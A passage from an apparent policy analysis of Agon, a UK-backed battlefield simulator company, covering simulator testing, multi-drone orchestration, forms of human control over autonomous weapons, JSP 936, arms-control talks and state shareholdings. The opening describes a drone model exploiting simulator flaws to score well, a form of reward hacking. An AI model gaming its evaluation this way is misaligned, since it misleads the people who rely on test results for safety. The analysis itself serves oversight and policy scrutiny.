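Suppose the simulated jamming always fades smoothly with distance, while real jamming is patchy. Agon's model learns to save time by flying along the edge of the jammed area. A competitor's drone, trained partly on real flights, keeps well away and arrives later. The arena would rank Agon's model first, although the competitor's drone is safer in real jamming. Reward hacking is an extreme version of this problem.

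A company that owns the test can also run it as often as it likes. Vincent and colleagues describe what happens when a developer tests several versions and keeps the one with the best result. If 20 versions are equally good and each result comes with 95% confidence, confidence in the best result can fall to about 36%, because that version was probably lucky. To restore it to 95%, the developer has to hold each version to a stricter standard, so showing a failure rate below 0.1% would take almost 6,000 runs without a failure per version instead of 3,000. Outsiders can make this correction only if they know how many versions the company tried.

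The easiest remedy is to use hidden scenarios, which are missions the evaluator keeps secret so that the developer cannot train on them. This prevents memorisation, but the developer learns a little about the missions from each result, so the evaluator must limit the number of attempts and replace old missions. Hidden scenarios also don't address shared errors if they run on the same simulator. In the jamming example, Agon's model would do just as well on a secret map.

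An outside evaluator can address more of the problem, especially with a different simulator. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, expects the test agency to assess a model itself before accrediting it. Under the 2024 manual, officials should also write contracts that give the government access to the simulation tools, the results and the contractor's experts. Britain could ask for similar access to Agon's engine, but British officials would also have a small conflict of interest because the state now owns shares in the company.

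Of these remedies, only live checks test the simulator against real flights. The evaluator should choose simulated missions at random to fly for real, and Agon should submit its predictions before the flights. If Agon picked the missions, it could choose easy ones, and the correction would make the whole simulator look more accurate than it is. Badithela's team chose its real tests at random for the same reason.

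Agon has a reasonable reply to some of this. At its launch, it promised reproducible evidence, which would let a ministry check a suspicious result. If each manufacturer used its own private simulator, nobody could compare the scores. Reproducible results can still be wrong, but other people can at least find the error and correct it.

A shared error also matters less when the buyer only wants to know which machine is better. If the arena overstates every interceptor's reliability by 5 points, their order stays the same. Badithela and colleagues cite earlier studies in which simulators ranked robot models in much the same order as real tests did. The ranking becomes unreliable if only one bidder has trained in the arena, because the error then favours that bidder. A ministry could reasonably use Agon's arena to compare interceptors trained elsewhere, but it would need a different test for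 any model that Agon had trained.

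## What does orchestration involve, and which decisions must people keep?

Orchestration, the third job the Cabinet Office listed for Agon, involves coordinating several machines, whereas training and testing can deal with one drone at a time. It covers which machine gets which task, what information they share, and what each one does when it loses contact. It also affects how much a person decides, since one operator can't closely watch thirty drones.

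### Handing out the tasks

Suppose an army has two drones and wants each to search one of two areas. The flying times are:

| | To area 1 | To area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Drone A** | 4 minutes | 6 minutes |
| **Drone B** | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |

Drone A can reach area 1 in 4 minutes or area 2 in 6, and drone B can reach area 1 in 5 minutes or area 2 in 10. The total flight time is lowest, at 11 minutes, when A goes to area 2 and B goes to area 1. The obvious method, assigning the shortest trip first, sends A to area 1 and B to area 2, for a total of 14 minutes.

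With two drones, a planner can compare both options. Ten drones and ten areas allow more than 3.6 million options, but a computer doesn't have to try them all. The mathematician Harold Kuhn published an efficient way to find the lowest total in 1955, and an ordinary laptop can now do this for a hundred drones in a fraction of a second.

Choosing what to minimise is harder. Total flying time matters if batteries are short. If the army wants drones over both areas as soon as possible, only the longer trip matters, because the drones fly at the same time. In this example the second plan is better on both measures. But if drone B needed 9 minutes to reach area 1 instead of 5, the first plan would have the lower total (14 minutes against 15), while the second would still cover both areas sooner (after 9 minutes instead of 10). Somebody has to decide which measure matters more, and in a real operation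 they would also have to weigh the risk of losing a drone or of flying an armed one over a town.

The flying times also change during a mission. A planner that recalculates whenever the wind shifts could send the drones back and forth between the two areas without searching either, so it needs a rule for when to keep an imperfect plan.

### Sharing what the drones see

A planner also needs data on what the drones have found, and this data is always slightly old. A lorry driving at 60 km/h covers a kilometre every minute, so when a report arrives two minutes late, the lorry may be up to 2 km from its reported position. Two drones may also report the same lorry from different sides, and a planner that counts it twice will send two drones after it. To avoid this, each report needs at least a time, a position and a confidence level.

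The British armed forces want to share information in this way on a much larger scale. Their planned Digital Targeting Web would connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons on land, at sea and in the air. Noah Sylvia of the defence think tank RUSI concluded in *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* (2026) that the web's success depends on aligning organisations, trust and operational focus as well as technology.

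Agon has published almost nothing about its own method. The summary of the Cabinet Office's release used the word "orchestrate", but the work described in the release was training and testing, and Tristam Constant's list in it was "train, test, and evolve". It is unclear whether Agon plans to sell software that directs real drones or only a place where other companies can test theirs. An error in software that directs drones could send a weapon to the wrong place, whereas whoever checks the test results would have a chance to catch an error in the testing system before it did harm.

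### When the link fails

Jamming can undo the 11-minute plan. Suppose it cuts off both drones before they receive their orders, and each falls back on a simple rule to search the nearest area. Drone A goes to area 1 because 4 minutes is less than 6, and drone B goes there too because 5 is less than 10. Neither drone searches area 2, although each choice was sensible given the information that drone had.

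If the drones can still reach each other by radio, they can exchange their flying times and each do the planner's calculation. If they can't, they need a plan stored before take-off, such as "A takes area 2, B takes area 1". This plan fails if the enemy shoots down drone B, because drone A can't detect that area 1 is now uncovered. Designers could program A to check area 1 afterwards, but it would usually repeat work that B had already done.

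In each case, the drones make decisions that a central planner used to make. Each drone has information about only its own part of the operation, whereas the planner could see all of it.

An armed drone also needs a rule for what to do with its weapon if it loses contact. It could fly home, circle and wait, keep searching without firing, or carry on with the whole mission, including the attack. Flying home is the safest rule for civilians near the target, but it lets an enemy use a jammer to turn the drone back. A drone that carries on can't be turned back this way, but it attacks without anyone watching.

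### Three forms of human control

A person can control an autonomous weapon by approving each attack, by supervising the weapon with the power to stop it, or by setting limits before launch. Soldiers often call the first "in the loop" and the second "on the loop". Some people call the third "out of the loop", though others object that a person who sets the limits still exercises control.

| Form of control | What the person does | If the link fails |
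|---|---|---|
| **Approval** | Agrees to each attack before it happens | No attack can go ahead |
| **Supervision** | Watches, and stops the weapon if something looks wrong | The attack goes ahead, unless the weapon has a rule against it |
| **Limits set in advance** | Fixes the area, the time and the kinds of target | The limits still apply, but nobody can change them |

Approval and supervision can look similar on a screen, but if the link to the operator is lost, a weapon that needs approval does nothing while a supervised weapon continues. Jamming therefore removes the person's power to stop a supervised weapon when its behaviour may be hardest to predict.

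Human approval and supervision both depend on having enough time. If thirty drones attack within a minute and an operator needs ten seconds to check each one, the operator can approve shots at only six. A supervisor could let the system engage all thirty but would have an average of two seconds per drone to notice a mistake.

Limits set in advance avoid this problem, but they can't reflect anything that happens after launch. A commander might check that a 5 km square is empty of civilians, then allow a drone to attack armoured vehicles there for 20 minutes. If a bus full of refugees stops beside a tank in the twelfth minute, attacking the tank is still within the limits.

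Many weapons could combine these forms, for example by requiring approval while the link works and relying on preset limits when it fails. By jamming the link, the enemy could then choose when people lose direct control, so commanders would have to be satisfied before launch that the preset limits are adequate without human approval.

### What British policy allows

British policy leaves room for all three forms. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting the limits within which it operates.

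The ministry argued that constant supervision can be an unnecessary constraint. It gave the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons, where the ship's defences may need to fire faster than a person could react. A missile at five times the speed of sound covers about 1.7 km a second, so a crew that detected one 30 km away would have less than 18 seconds to respond. Navies have accepted this reasoning for slower missiles for decades. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, cited an estimate that 89 countries have automatic air defence systems, and Britain operates one called Phalanx.

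The same policy states that Britain has no "fully autonomous weapon systems" and does not intend to develop any. But preset limits can count as human involvement, so a drone that chose its own targets within an agreed area might not be "fully autonomous" in the ministry's sense. The campaign group Drone Wars UK told Computer Weekly that the ministry's claims were "vague to the point of meaninglessness". That is harsh, but the policy does not say how large an area a commander may set, for how long, or how much time a supervisor needs. The ministry says the right form of control has to be worked out case by case.

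The 2022 policy sets only general standards for training and test evidence. Systems must be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure", and the ministry must be able to audit either the system or its outputs. Responsibility can extend to the companies that build or integrate the AI, which could include Agon.

The 2022 policy may change. Charles Clover reported in the Financial Times article *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* that ministers were re-examining it and that some officials wanted human involvement to be optional. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, said he wanted a human in the loop, but added that "you must have the ability to take the human out of the loop". The debate began before Andy Burnham became prime minister in summer 2026, since a blog post of 2 June, *Lethal strikes without human approval* (2026), had already quoted the report. No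 replacement policy appears to be public.

The newspaper described the existing constraint as a rule that humans should always choose the targets. The 2022 policy is looser, as the ship example shows, so part of what the officials wanted may already be possible.

### What JSP 936 requires of a supplier

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, sets out the detailed requirements. It covers both of Agon's planned lines of work, because its examples include reinforcement learning in autonomous systems and AI that allocates tasks among crewed and uncrewed forces. The directive applies to the ministry's staff directly and to suppliers through their contracts.

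| Requirement | What it could mean for a drone model trained by Agon |
|---|---|
| A clear description of the conditions in which the AI works, with limits on what it may do | A list of the terrain, weather and jamming the model can handle |
| Separate data for training, testing and final verification | No reuse of training missions in the final test |
| A documented origin for all training and test data | Records of where Agon's intelligence on current wars comes from |
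| Tests at the edges of those conditions, and safe behaviour beyond them | Evidence of what the drone does when it meets a kind of jamming it was not trained for |
| Analysis of any difference between the test environment and the final system | A measured comparison of simulated and real flights |
| New tests after every update | Proof that a retrained drone can still do what the old version did |

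All of these are compulsory, but the clause closest to Agon's business, on synthetic data, is only a recommendation. It advises teams to validate such data "from the perspective of the AI", since a model can rely on details a person would not notice. If every enemy drone in a simulator has unusually sharp edges, for example, a model may learn to identify drones by those edges and miss a real one in fog.

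JSP 936 requires the evidence to match the risk, but it does not set a number of tests or an acceptable failure rate. As the risk rises, approval must come from a more senior person. Moderate risks can be approved within one part of the armed forces, while severe and critical ones go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant and occasionally to ministers. A system that behaves outside acceptable bounds must come out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

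In practice the directive may be less strict. Its cover note calls it "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that can't meet a requirement may assess the risk and plan how to comply later. Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow examined the problem in a June 2026 paper. According to a summary on the research site PulseAugur, they found practical difficulties in applying the directive and a need for better assurance methods. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the American think tank CSIS, made a similar point about contracts. JSP 936 requires monitoring "at an appropriate rate", but this does not yet translate into concrete contract terms, such as weekly or yearly checks.

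The Defence AI Centre has published a handbook to fill some of these gaps. The law firm Burges Salmon called it an important indication of how the ministry expects suppliers to design AI and provide evidence for it.

The ministry promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review of the November 2024 version was due by November 2026. No revised version appears to be public. In *AI in defence*, written after the ministry's AI Model Arena opened in March 2026, the law firm Hogan Lovells still treated the directive as the main framework.

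### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions is older than either policy and, unlike them, is international law. When a state that has joined the protocol studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". British reviewers consider whether forces could use the weapon while following four principles:

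- **distinction**, which means telling civilians from fighters;
- **necessity**, which allows only the force needed for a legitimate military purpose;
- **humanity**, which rules out needless suffering;
- **proportionality**, which forbids attacks likely to harm civilians excessively compared with the military gain.

Article 36 places the duty on the state and requires nothing directly of a company like Agon. But reviewers can't assess a weapon without evidence, and JSP 936 requires an analysis of which functions belong to people and which to the AI, partly to support legal reviews. The simulator itself is presumably not a weapon, but a model that chooses targets for a drone would be part of one.

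The evidence reviewers need depends on where forces plan to use the weapon. Suppose tests show that a ground-attack drone mistakes one civilian vehicle in 200 for a military one. That might never matter in an empty desert, but over a road with 1,000 civilian vehicles an hour, it would produce about five wrong targets an hour. Reviewers could approve the drone for the desert and forbid its use over roads, but only if the tests included realistic civilian traffic. A simulator designed mainly for battles between machines may include little of this traffic.

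Updates also complicate legal review, because lawyers review a particular version of a weapon and a company that trains models in a simulator can produce a new version every week. JSP 936 requires new tests after an update, but neither it nor the 2022 policy specifies how large a change must be to require another legal review.

### The talks in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, though states have discussed one for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This convention has separate protocols for particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so in practice any one of the 128 member states can block a decision.

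The convention's latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, two days before the government announced the Agon deal. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the conference did not authorise treaty negotiations. A group of government experts will draw up an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. The US preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

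In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) described how the text grew weaker during the last night. His newsletter is openly critical of the outcome, but the account is detailed. Most states had supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objected, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the text no longer included the prohibitions.

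The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate and repeated its call for binding rules. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, but under the consensus rule even a large majority could not start negotiations.

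Britain has preferred to build agreed standards of behaviour. In the 2022 policy, the Ministry of Defence wrote that states would struggle to agree on definitions of autonomy and that a text could become outdated as the technology changed. It wanted states to agree instead on which characteristics would make a weapon inherently unable to comply with the law. The *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* also referred to developing "norms and standards" with allies. Neither JURIST nor Løvold reported what Britain argued in November 2026, and JURIST did not name Britain among the seven states leading the push for a protocol.

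Both sides use the phrase "meaningful human control". The Red Cross wants rules that preserve it, and the ministry says its policy is grounded in it. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, 42 states used the phrase in a joint statement in September 2025. The two sides disagree about who should define it and whether a state that ignores the definition would be breaking the law.

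After the US and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, 2026). No written statement from the talks included the agreement. It may still be useful as a signal, but without a text nobody can tell whether a weapon with preset limits would comply.

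Agon is unlikely to face new global rules before the end of 2028, but some of its European customers may set their own sooner. Austria, Belgium and Ireland were among the seven states leading the push for a protocol, and they could adopt stricter national rules than Britain's.

### Does speed make autonomy necessary?

Constant's case for "agentic warfare" rests largely on speed. If an opponent's weapons act in seconds, an army that waits for human approval may lose before approval arrives. British ministers and officials have made similar arguments.

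The argument from speed is convincing for a ship under missile attack. The crew has only seconds to respond, a missile is hard to confuse with anything civilian, and shooting it down is unlikely to hurt anyone. The argument is much less convincing for a drone searching a town for a rocket launcher, because the attacker usually has minutes or hours and a mistake would do far more harm. A better argument for autonomy in that case is that jamming may prevent the drone from asking for permission, however much time it has. But the drone can still fly home, so the army has to weigh a lost opportunity against the risk of a wrongful attack.

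Opponents also warn that speed leads to escalation. Suppose two hostile ships both have automatic weapons, and one ship's radar mistakes a flock of birds for a missile. If its weapons fire at the other ship, that ship's weapons may fire back before either captain knows what happened. Waiting for a person to decide gives people a chance to notice that something is wrong. Preset limits can also reduce the danger. For example, the system could be allowed to shoot at incoming missiles but never at the ship that seems to have launched them, which would keep most of the benefit of speed in defence.

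Recent cases do not clearly favour either side. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) says that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in Ukraine from a weapon with no human involvement. It also describes an American strike on a school in Iran, in which an algorithm reportedly chose the target from out-of-date data and the people overseeing it failed to catch the error. Supporters of autonomy can argue that people are unreliable too, while campaigners can reply that AI had made the process too fast for anyone to check properly. Chris Cole of Drone Wars UK warned in Computer Weekly that speeding up targeting "significantly erodes human oversight and accountability".

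Accountability becomes harder to establish as more companies share the work. If a drone with an Agon model killed civilians, investigators might look at the commander who set its limits, the manufacturer that installed the model, Agon, and the official who accepted the test results. JSP 936 requires clear lines of responsibility before anyone uses the system, so the ministry should know whom to question. But it might not find anyone at fault, because all four could have followed the rules and the model could still have failed in a way that no test revealed.

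A binding ban would help with this in some cases. Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. A state that joined such a ban and used one anyway would have broken the law whether or not the model made an error. But Russia would probably not join, and British soldiers could face weapons that Britain had given up. Supporters of a treaty point to the bans on landmines and cluster bombs, which states negotiated outside the convention and without Russia or the US. Those treaties made the weapons less acceptable, but Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

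Better testing can make autonomous weapons safer, and Cole and Wilkinson themselves want mandatory tests. But to show that a weapon is safe enough, the ministry needs something to compare it with. JSP 936 suggests one standard, that an AI replacing a human decision should pose no greater risk than the person did. In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) criticised the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without good records of how often human decisions kill civilians, nobody can tell whether a machine does better.

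The ministry should also test how well operators catch the machine's mistakes. Agon's simulator, if it works as described, could include deliberate mistakes, such as a drone targeting an ambulance, and measure how many of them an operator catches. If operators caught 90% on a quiet day but 30% in a simulated mass attack, the ministry would know not to rely on their supervision in a real one. Simulated drones can run much faster than real time, but these tests would have to run at the operator's pace. Three thousand two-minute missions would take 100 hours of an operator's attention, and fatigue would make the results worse.

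## Can a small shareholding give Britain control of the technology?

A stake of a few per cent makes the state a part-owner of Agon, but it cannot guarantee the Ministry of Defence continued access to Agon's simulator, which the ministry would need for testing its operators there. The most useful rights, such as permission to change the code, come from contracts and laws.

It is hard to check whether Britain has "sovereign" defence AI because ministers have not specified what they want to control. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, they have declined to list the country's sovereign capabilities, citing national security. Westminster Brief's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June that sovereignty means having the "capability, access and influence" to make technology serve British interests. In another debate recorded by Westminster Brief, an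 MP on the Commons science committee proposed a stricter test, that a foreign power must not be able to switch the technology off.

The MP's test applies a little differently to a simulator than to a weapon. If Agon's servers went down, drones already trained on them would keep flying. But the army could not retrain those drones when the enemy changed its jamming, so the damage would build up over weeks or months.

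### Six things to check

| Test | What is known of Agon | What could secure it |
|---|---|---|
| **Ownership:** who can sell the company? | British, European and American investors, whose stakes are not public | A special share, or takeover screening |
| **Staff and data:** where are they? | Offices in London and Berlin, with no public breakdown | Conditions in an investment, contract or takeover order |
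| **Code:** may Britain change it as well as use it? | No public licence | A contract |
| **Computing:** who could cut it off? | No named supplier | A copy that runs on the ministry's own machines |
| **Exports:** whose permission does Agon need? | Probably Britain's, and Germany's for work done in Berlin | Records of where each part of the code came from |
| **Continuity:** what if Agon is sold or fails? | No public plan | A licence that survives a sale, and a spare copy of the code |

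Agon's American investors, including XYZ, Lux Capital and Roelof Botha, do not by themselves put it under American control, but they are likely to affect who controls it later. Venture capital firms have to return money to their own investors, usually within about ten years, so they will eventually want to sell their shares. They could do so if Agon lists on a stock exchange or if a larger company buys it, and many of the companies that could afford to buy it are American.

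The Berlin office matters more for the location test. Agon could move engineers from London to Berlin and still meet its aim of building "in Europe, for Europe", but this would be a loss for Britain. Will Bushby of Sovereign AI, the state's investor, also grouped Britain with Europe when he said in the Cabinet Office's announcement that it was not enough for "the UK and Europe" to deploy this technology, and that they needed to be able to build it.

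The fund does not require companies to stay in Britain, according to *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith. It relies instead on incentives such as computing time and visas. Travers Smith thought this was probably the right approach because compulsion rarely produces the best companies. The law firm Bristows noted that other national funds often ask companies to keep their research in the country.

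A right to use the simulator is also weaker than a right to change it. If a new Russian jammer appeared, the ministry would have to wait for Agon to add it to the simulator, unless the ministry had the source code, permission to edit it, and its own engineers who understood the code.

Agon could use Britain's public supercomputers, but these run on American-designed chips. That is still safer than renting time in an American company's data centre, because the existing chips would keep working if the US stopped selling Britain new ones. The government also wants to reduce its dependence on American chips. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* describes a £1.1 billion plan that sets aside £750 million for a national supercomputer and British chips.

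Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting told SC Media UK that an organisation can run its own systems securely and still depend on another country for the most capable AI models. He called this operational sovereignty without strategic sovereignty. The same could be true of Agon if it builds its military models on top of a foreign one. Agon has not explained what it will build them on.

Continuity is probably the cheapest of the six to secure. Under an escrow arrangement, a software company deposits its source code with a third party, which gives it to the customer if the company goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. The ministry would have to check that the deposited version works and is up to date. It would also need the simulated enemies and maps, because a battlefield simulator is of little use without them.

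### What votes can and cannot do

British company law gives shareholders more power as their share of the votes rises.

| Share of the votes | What the holder can normally do |
|---|---|
| Any | Vote at general meetings and receive the annual accounts |
| 5% | Make the directors call a general meeting |
| More than 25% | Block changes to the company's constitution |
| More than 50% | Appoint and remove directors |

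The two funds may count as one shareholder. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in May that Sovereign AI would buy shares through British Technology Investments Ltd, which NSSIF also uses (Parallel Parliament, *Sovereign AI Fund*, 2026). If each fund paid £10 million, British Technology Investments would own between 5.0% and 5.8% of Agon. That is just enough to demand a general meeting, but the other shareholders could outvote it there.

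The funds might have more power within their own class of shares. British law normally requires the holders of three-quarters of a class to approve any change to its rights. If this round created a new class, and the funds supplied $26 million of the $70 million, they would hold 37% of it and could block such a change. That power would protect the value of their investment, but it would not stop Agon from moving its engineers to California.

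A small shareholding might not let Britain stop a sale of the company. Shareholders' agreements often include a drag-along clause, which lets a majority that wants to sell force the other shareholders to sell too. A small investor can negotiate a veto over a sale, but private investors would dislike giving one to a government, because it could deter buyers and lower the price.

A small stake is more useful for getting information than for control. Investors usually receive regular accounts and hear early when a company is running out of money or talking to a buyer. An official who learns of a possible sale six months ahead has time to negotiate a licence or find a British investor. The government may well get such early warning from Agon, though that depends on the unpublished terms of the investment.

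### Special shares, contracts and export licences

A special share, or "golden share", gives its owner a veto over particular decisions, however small the holding. The British government has one, with a face value of £1, in BAE Systems, the country's largest defence company. It lets the government block changes to rules that stop any foreign investor from holding more than 15% of the votes and require the chief executive to be British. This gives the government more control over BAE's ownership than £10 million of ordinary shares would give it over Agon's.

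Other governments use golden shares too. The White House took one in US Steel as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy it, according to the law firm TLT. The British government could ask for one in Agon, but the cost would be higher than for BAE. A young company needs new investors every year or two, and many would pay less for shares in a company they might never be allowed to sell to a foreign buyer.

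A procurement contract is the most direct way to get rights over the product. Without owning any shares, the ministry could pay for a licence that lets it run the simulator on its own secure computers, edit the code, share it with other British suppliers and keep using it if Agon is sold. The government has also committed to spend up to £100 million on British AI hardware once it reaches a set standard of performance, according to Kendall's reply to MPs in December 2025. A similar commitment for simulators could specify a measured accuracy against real flights and the rights that Britain needs.

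Export controls let the government block a sale to a hostile country even if every shareholder wants it. Britain's list of controlled military goods covers equipment for simulating military scenarios and the software for it, so Agon probably needs a licence to sell its simulator abroad. Sending the code to its own Berlin office can count as an export too, though a general licence may cover routine transfers. But the government can't use export controls to make Agon supply the British army, stay in London or keep improving its product.

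Agon may also need permission from other governments. Germany can control exports of whatever Agon develops in Berlin, and American rules can apply to foreign products that contain certain American technology. Germany was able to hold up a British sale of Typhoon fighters to Saudi Arabia for years, until 2024, because German companies make part of the aircraft. If engineers in London and Berlin write the simulator together, Britain may find it hard to export or share it without German consent. The simulator would then not meet the strict definition of a sovereign capability, even though Germany is an ally.

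### Screening a takeover

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers examine, restrict or block a purchase that might harm national security. It covers British as well as foreign buyers. In sensitive fields, including AI, defence, and military and dual-use technology, a buyer generally needs approval before its holding of a company's shares or votes passes 25%, 50% or 75%. A deal completed without the required approval is legally void.

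Ministers can also call in deals for stakes below 25% if the buyer would gain material influence over the company's policy, and they can do so up to five years after a deal is completed. An initial review normally takes up to 30 working days, and a full assessment takes longer.

The Act covers some deals that don't involve buying a company. In 2022 the government stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensor technology to a Chinese company, partly because the technology could be useful for drones. It could use the same power if Agon tried to license its simulator to a buyer that raised security concerns, or if an administrator sold the code after Agon became insolvent.

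But the Act applies only when there is an acquisition. If Agon gradually hired all its new engineers in Berlin, or its best people left for an American competitor, there might be nothing to review. Because Agon consists mostly of people and software, Britain may be more likely to lose the technology this way than through an acquisition.

### Oxford Ionics

The 2025 sale of Oxford Ionics shows what a British government does when a foreign company buys a start-up it has supported. Oxford Ionics, founded in 2019, makes quantum computers that use trapped ions, which are charged atoms held in place by electric fields. NSSIF gave it £2 million in 2023 (insideHPC, 2023; The Quantum Insider, *Oxford Ionics Secures £2 Million in Funding*, 2023). The state also became a customer in 2024, when Oxford Ionics sold a computer to Britain's National Quantum Computing Centre, according to IonQ, the American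 company that later bought the start-up.

IonQ agreed in June 2025 to buy the start-up for about $1.08 billion, nearly all of it in IonQ shares. IonQ's list of the start-up's investors did not include NSSIF, and it is unclear whether the fund still had a stake by then or whether its £2 million had ever bought shares.

Leonidas Theodosiou, a lawyer quoted in Morgan Lewis' *UK Set to Review Acquisition of Quantum Startup on National Security Grounds* (2025), said officials would probably look beyond the change of owner and consider whether the startup's intellectual property could move to the US or fall under American export controls. Either could weaken Britain's ability to "own, operate and protect" the technology at home.

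The government allowed IonQ to buy Oxford Ionics in September 2025 on two conditions, set out in its notice *Acquisition of Oxford Ionics Limited by IonQ Inc* (2025). The companies must keep current and future generations of the hardware in Britain, so that officials can have it independently assessed for government programmes. They must also keep the science, engineering and infrastructure work in Britain, including qualified staff, assets and manufacturing capacity. The notice gives no minimum number of employees and no end date.

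These conditions let Britain keep some of what Theodosiou called "operate and protect". It can still inspect the machines, and the people who make them should stay. But Britain gave up "own", because IonQ owns the company and decides what it develops next. The notice also contains nothing about American export controls.

The government has issued other such orders. In December 2025 it imposed conditions on an American-owned buyer's purchase of Oxford Nanoscience, which makes refrigerators for quantum computers, according to CMS's *Navigating UK investment screening rules amidst wave of investment in quantum technologies*. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* describes another case, in which the government required that its own observer sit on the board of a sensitive subsidiary. Investors often negotiate for this right, but the government obtained it through the Act.

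Ministers could have imposed all these conditions even if NSSIF had never invested in Oxford Ionics. The earlier investment may have helped officials understand the technology, but ministers' power to impose the conditions came from the Act. They would have the same power over a sale of Agon.

Similar conditions would be harder to write for Agon because software, unlike a quantum computer, can be copied. A foreign buyer could keep a complete copy of Agon's code in London but move all further development abroad, and the London copy could be out of date within a year or two. A useful order would therefore have to require regular updates and enough engineers to maintain the code, and give the ministry the right to change it.

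### Did this round need public money?

The best reason for the state to buy shares is that something valuable would not happen otherwise, which economists call additionality. There is little sign of this in the size of Agon's funding round. Private investors had already backed Agon twice, and one of them led the new round.

European defence start-ups could also raise money unusually easily. Resilience Media, Lunden's publication, projected in October that their funding would quadruple in 2026, to $10.5 billion. Agon's $70 million round is less than 1% of that. If each public fund invested between £1 million and £10 million, private investors supplied between $44 million and $67 million of the round, and they probably could have supplied the remaining $26 million or less as well.

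British companies tend to run short of capital after the seed stage. Travers Smith argued that the country has enough seed funding but too little for companies that are already growing, and that the fund does not obviously fix this. MPs on the science committee blamed a lack of investors willing to lead large rounds, Computer Weekly reported. In June, a member of the House of Lords raised the same problem and asked how ministers would keep companies in Britain once they were ready to expand. The minister acknowledged the problem and pointed to public computing, procurement and AI growth zones, none of which is a large investment.

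Ministers gave three reasons for the Agon investment that do not depend on a shortage of money.

The strongest argument for the investment is Britain's dependence on overseas suppliers. The science committee warned in July that partners could cut off Britain's access to critical technology "at the whim" of their governments. A British simulator would reduce that risk if it worked and if British forces had secure rights to it. The investment helps Agon build the simulator, but it does not appear to give British forces those rights.

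Jobs are a weaker reason for the investment. If Agon hires an engineer from another London AI company, that does not give Britain a new job. The benefit would be clearer if the investment persuaded Agon to hire in London instead of Berlin, or attracted someone from abroad.

Returns are possible but uncertain. If the Sovereign AI Fund paid £10 million for 2.9% of Agon, later funding rounds reduced its stake to 2%, and another company bought Agon for $4.5 billion, the fund would receive about £69 million. If Agon failed, the fund could lose its full £10 million. Michael Gaffney, a spokesperson for the fund, told EMEA Finance that not every company would succeed but that the fund "will" make a return for the Treasury. The fund opened in April and has no results yet to support that prediction.

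Another argument for taking shares is fairness. A parliamentary committee complained in October that UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, was not giving taxpayers value for money. *UK government urged to take stakes in publicly-funded tech firms* (Woollacott, 2026) reported calls for the state to own part of the companies it helps. If Agon receives free computing time and introductions to officials, a shareholding lets taxpayers recover some of the cost. By this reasoning, the investment could be worthwhile even if Agon did not need the cash.

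Government endorsement may be worth more to Agon than the money. Tristam Constant called the joint investment "a strong endorsement", and a foreign defence ministry may be more willing to meet a company that Britain's security fund, NSSIF, has examined. NSSIF's contacts with military users are also valuable. But officials could offer both the endorsement and the contacts through a paid trial, without buying shares.

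Such trials have to lead to orders, and the government admits that procurement is a problem. In the Lords debate in June, one member said Narayan himself had acknowledged that procurement was too hard for British start-ups. In October GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, warned that buying rules "designed for the 1900s" were making it harder to turn British technology into products, according to Resilience Media. Changing those rules might help Agon and its competitors more than another investment round.

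### Shareholder, customer and regulator

The state's roles can conflict. It now owns part of Agon, could become its customer, and would approve its exports, its takeover and some of the evidence for weapons trained in its simulator.

The money at stake is small. If the ministry gave Agon a £20 million contract and investors then valued the company at £100 million more, a 2.9% holding would gain £2.9 million on paper. That should not be enough to persuade anyone to buy a bad simulator. Embarrassment is a bigger risk. Ministers have praised Agon in public, so an official who found its simulator inaccurate would be criticising an investment the government had promoted.

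A competitor that lost a contract to Agon could also suspect favouritism, and might reasonably ask whether the buyer knew about the government's shareholding and whether it affected the decision.

A takeover would create the sharpest conflict between financial return and security. If an American company offered $3 billion for Agon, the public funds would profit from an unconditional sale, while strict security conditions could reduce the price or end the deal. The Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a Cabinet Office minister, imposed the Oxford Ionics conditions. The Cabinet Office also announced the Agon investment, so if it still handles screening, the same department could promote the company and decide whether a foreign buyer may acquire it.

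Some separation already exists. Narayan told Parliament that an independent investment committee would make the vast majority of the fund's investment decisions, and the board of British Technology Investments would decide exceptional cases. Formally, neither he nor the department would approve individual deals. The Procurement Act 2023 also requires public buyers to identify and deal with conflicts of interest.

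The government could add three further safeguards at little cost:

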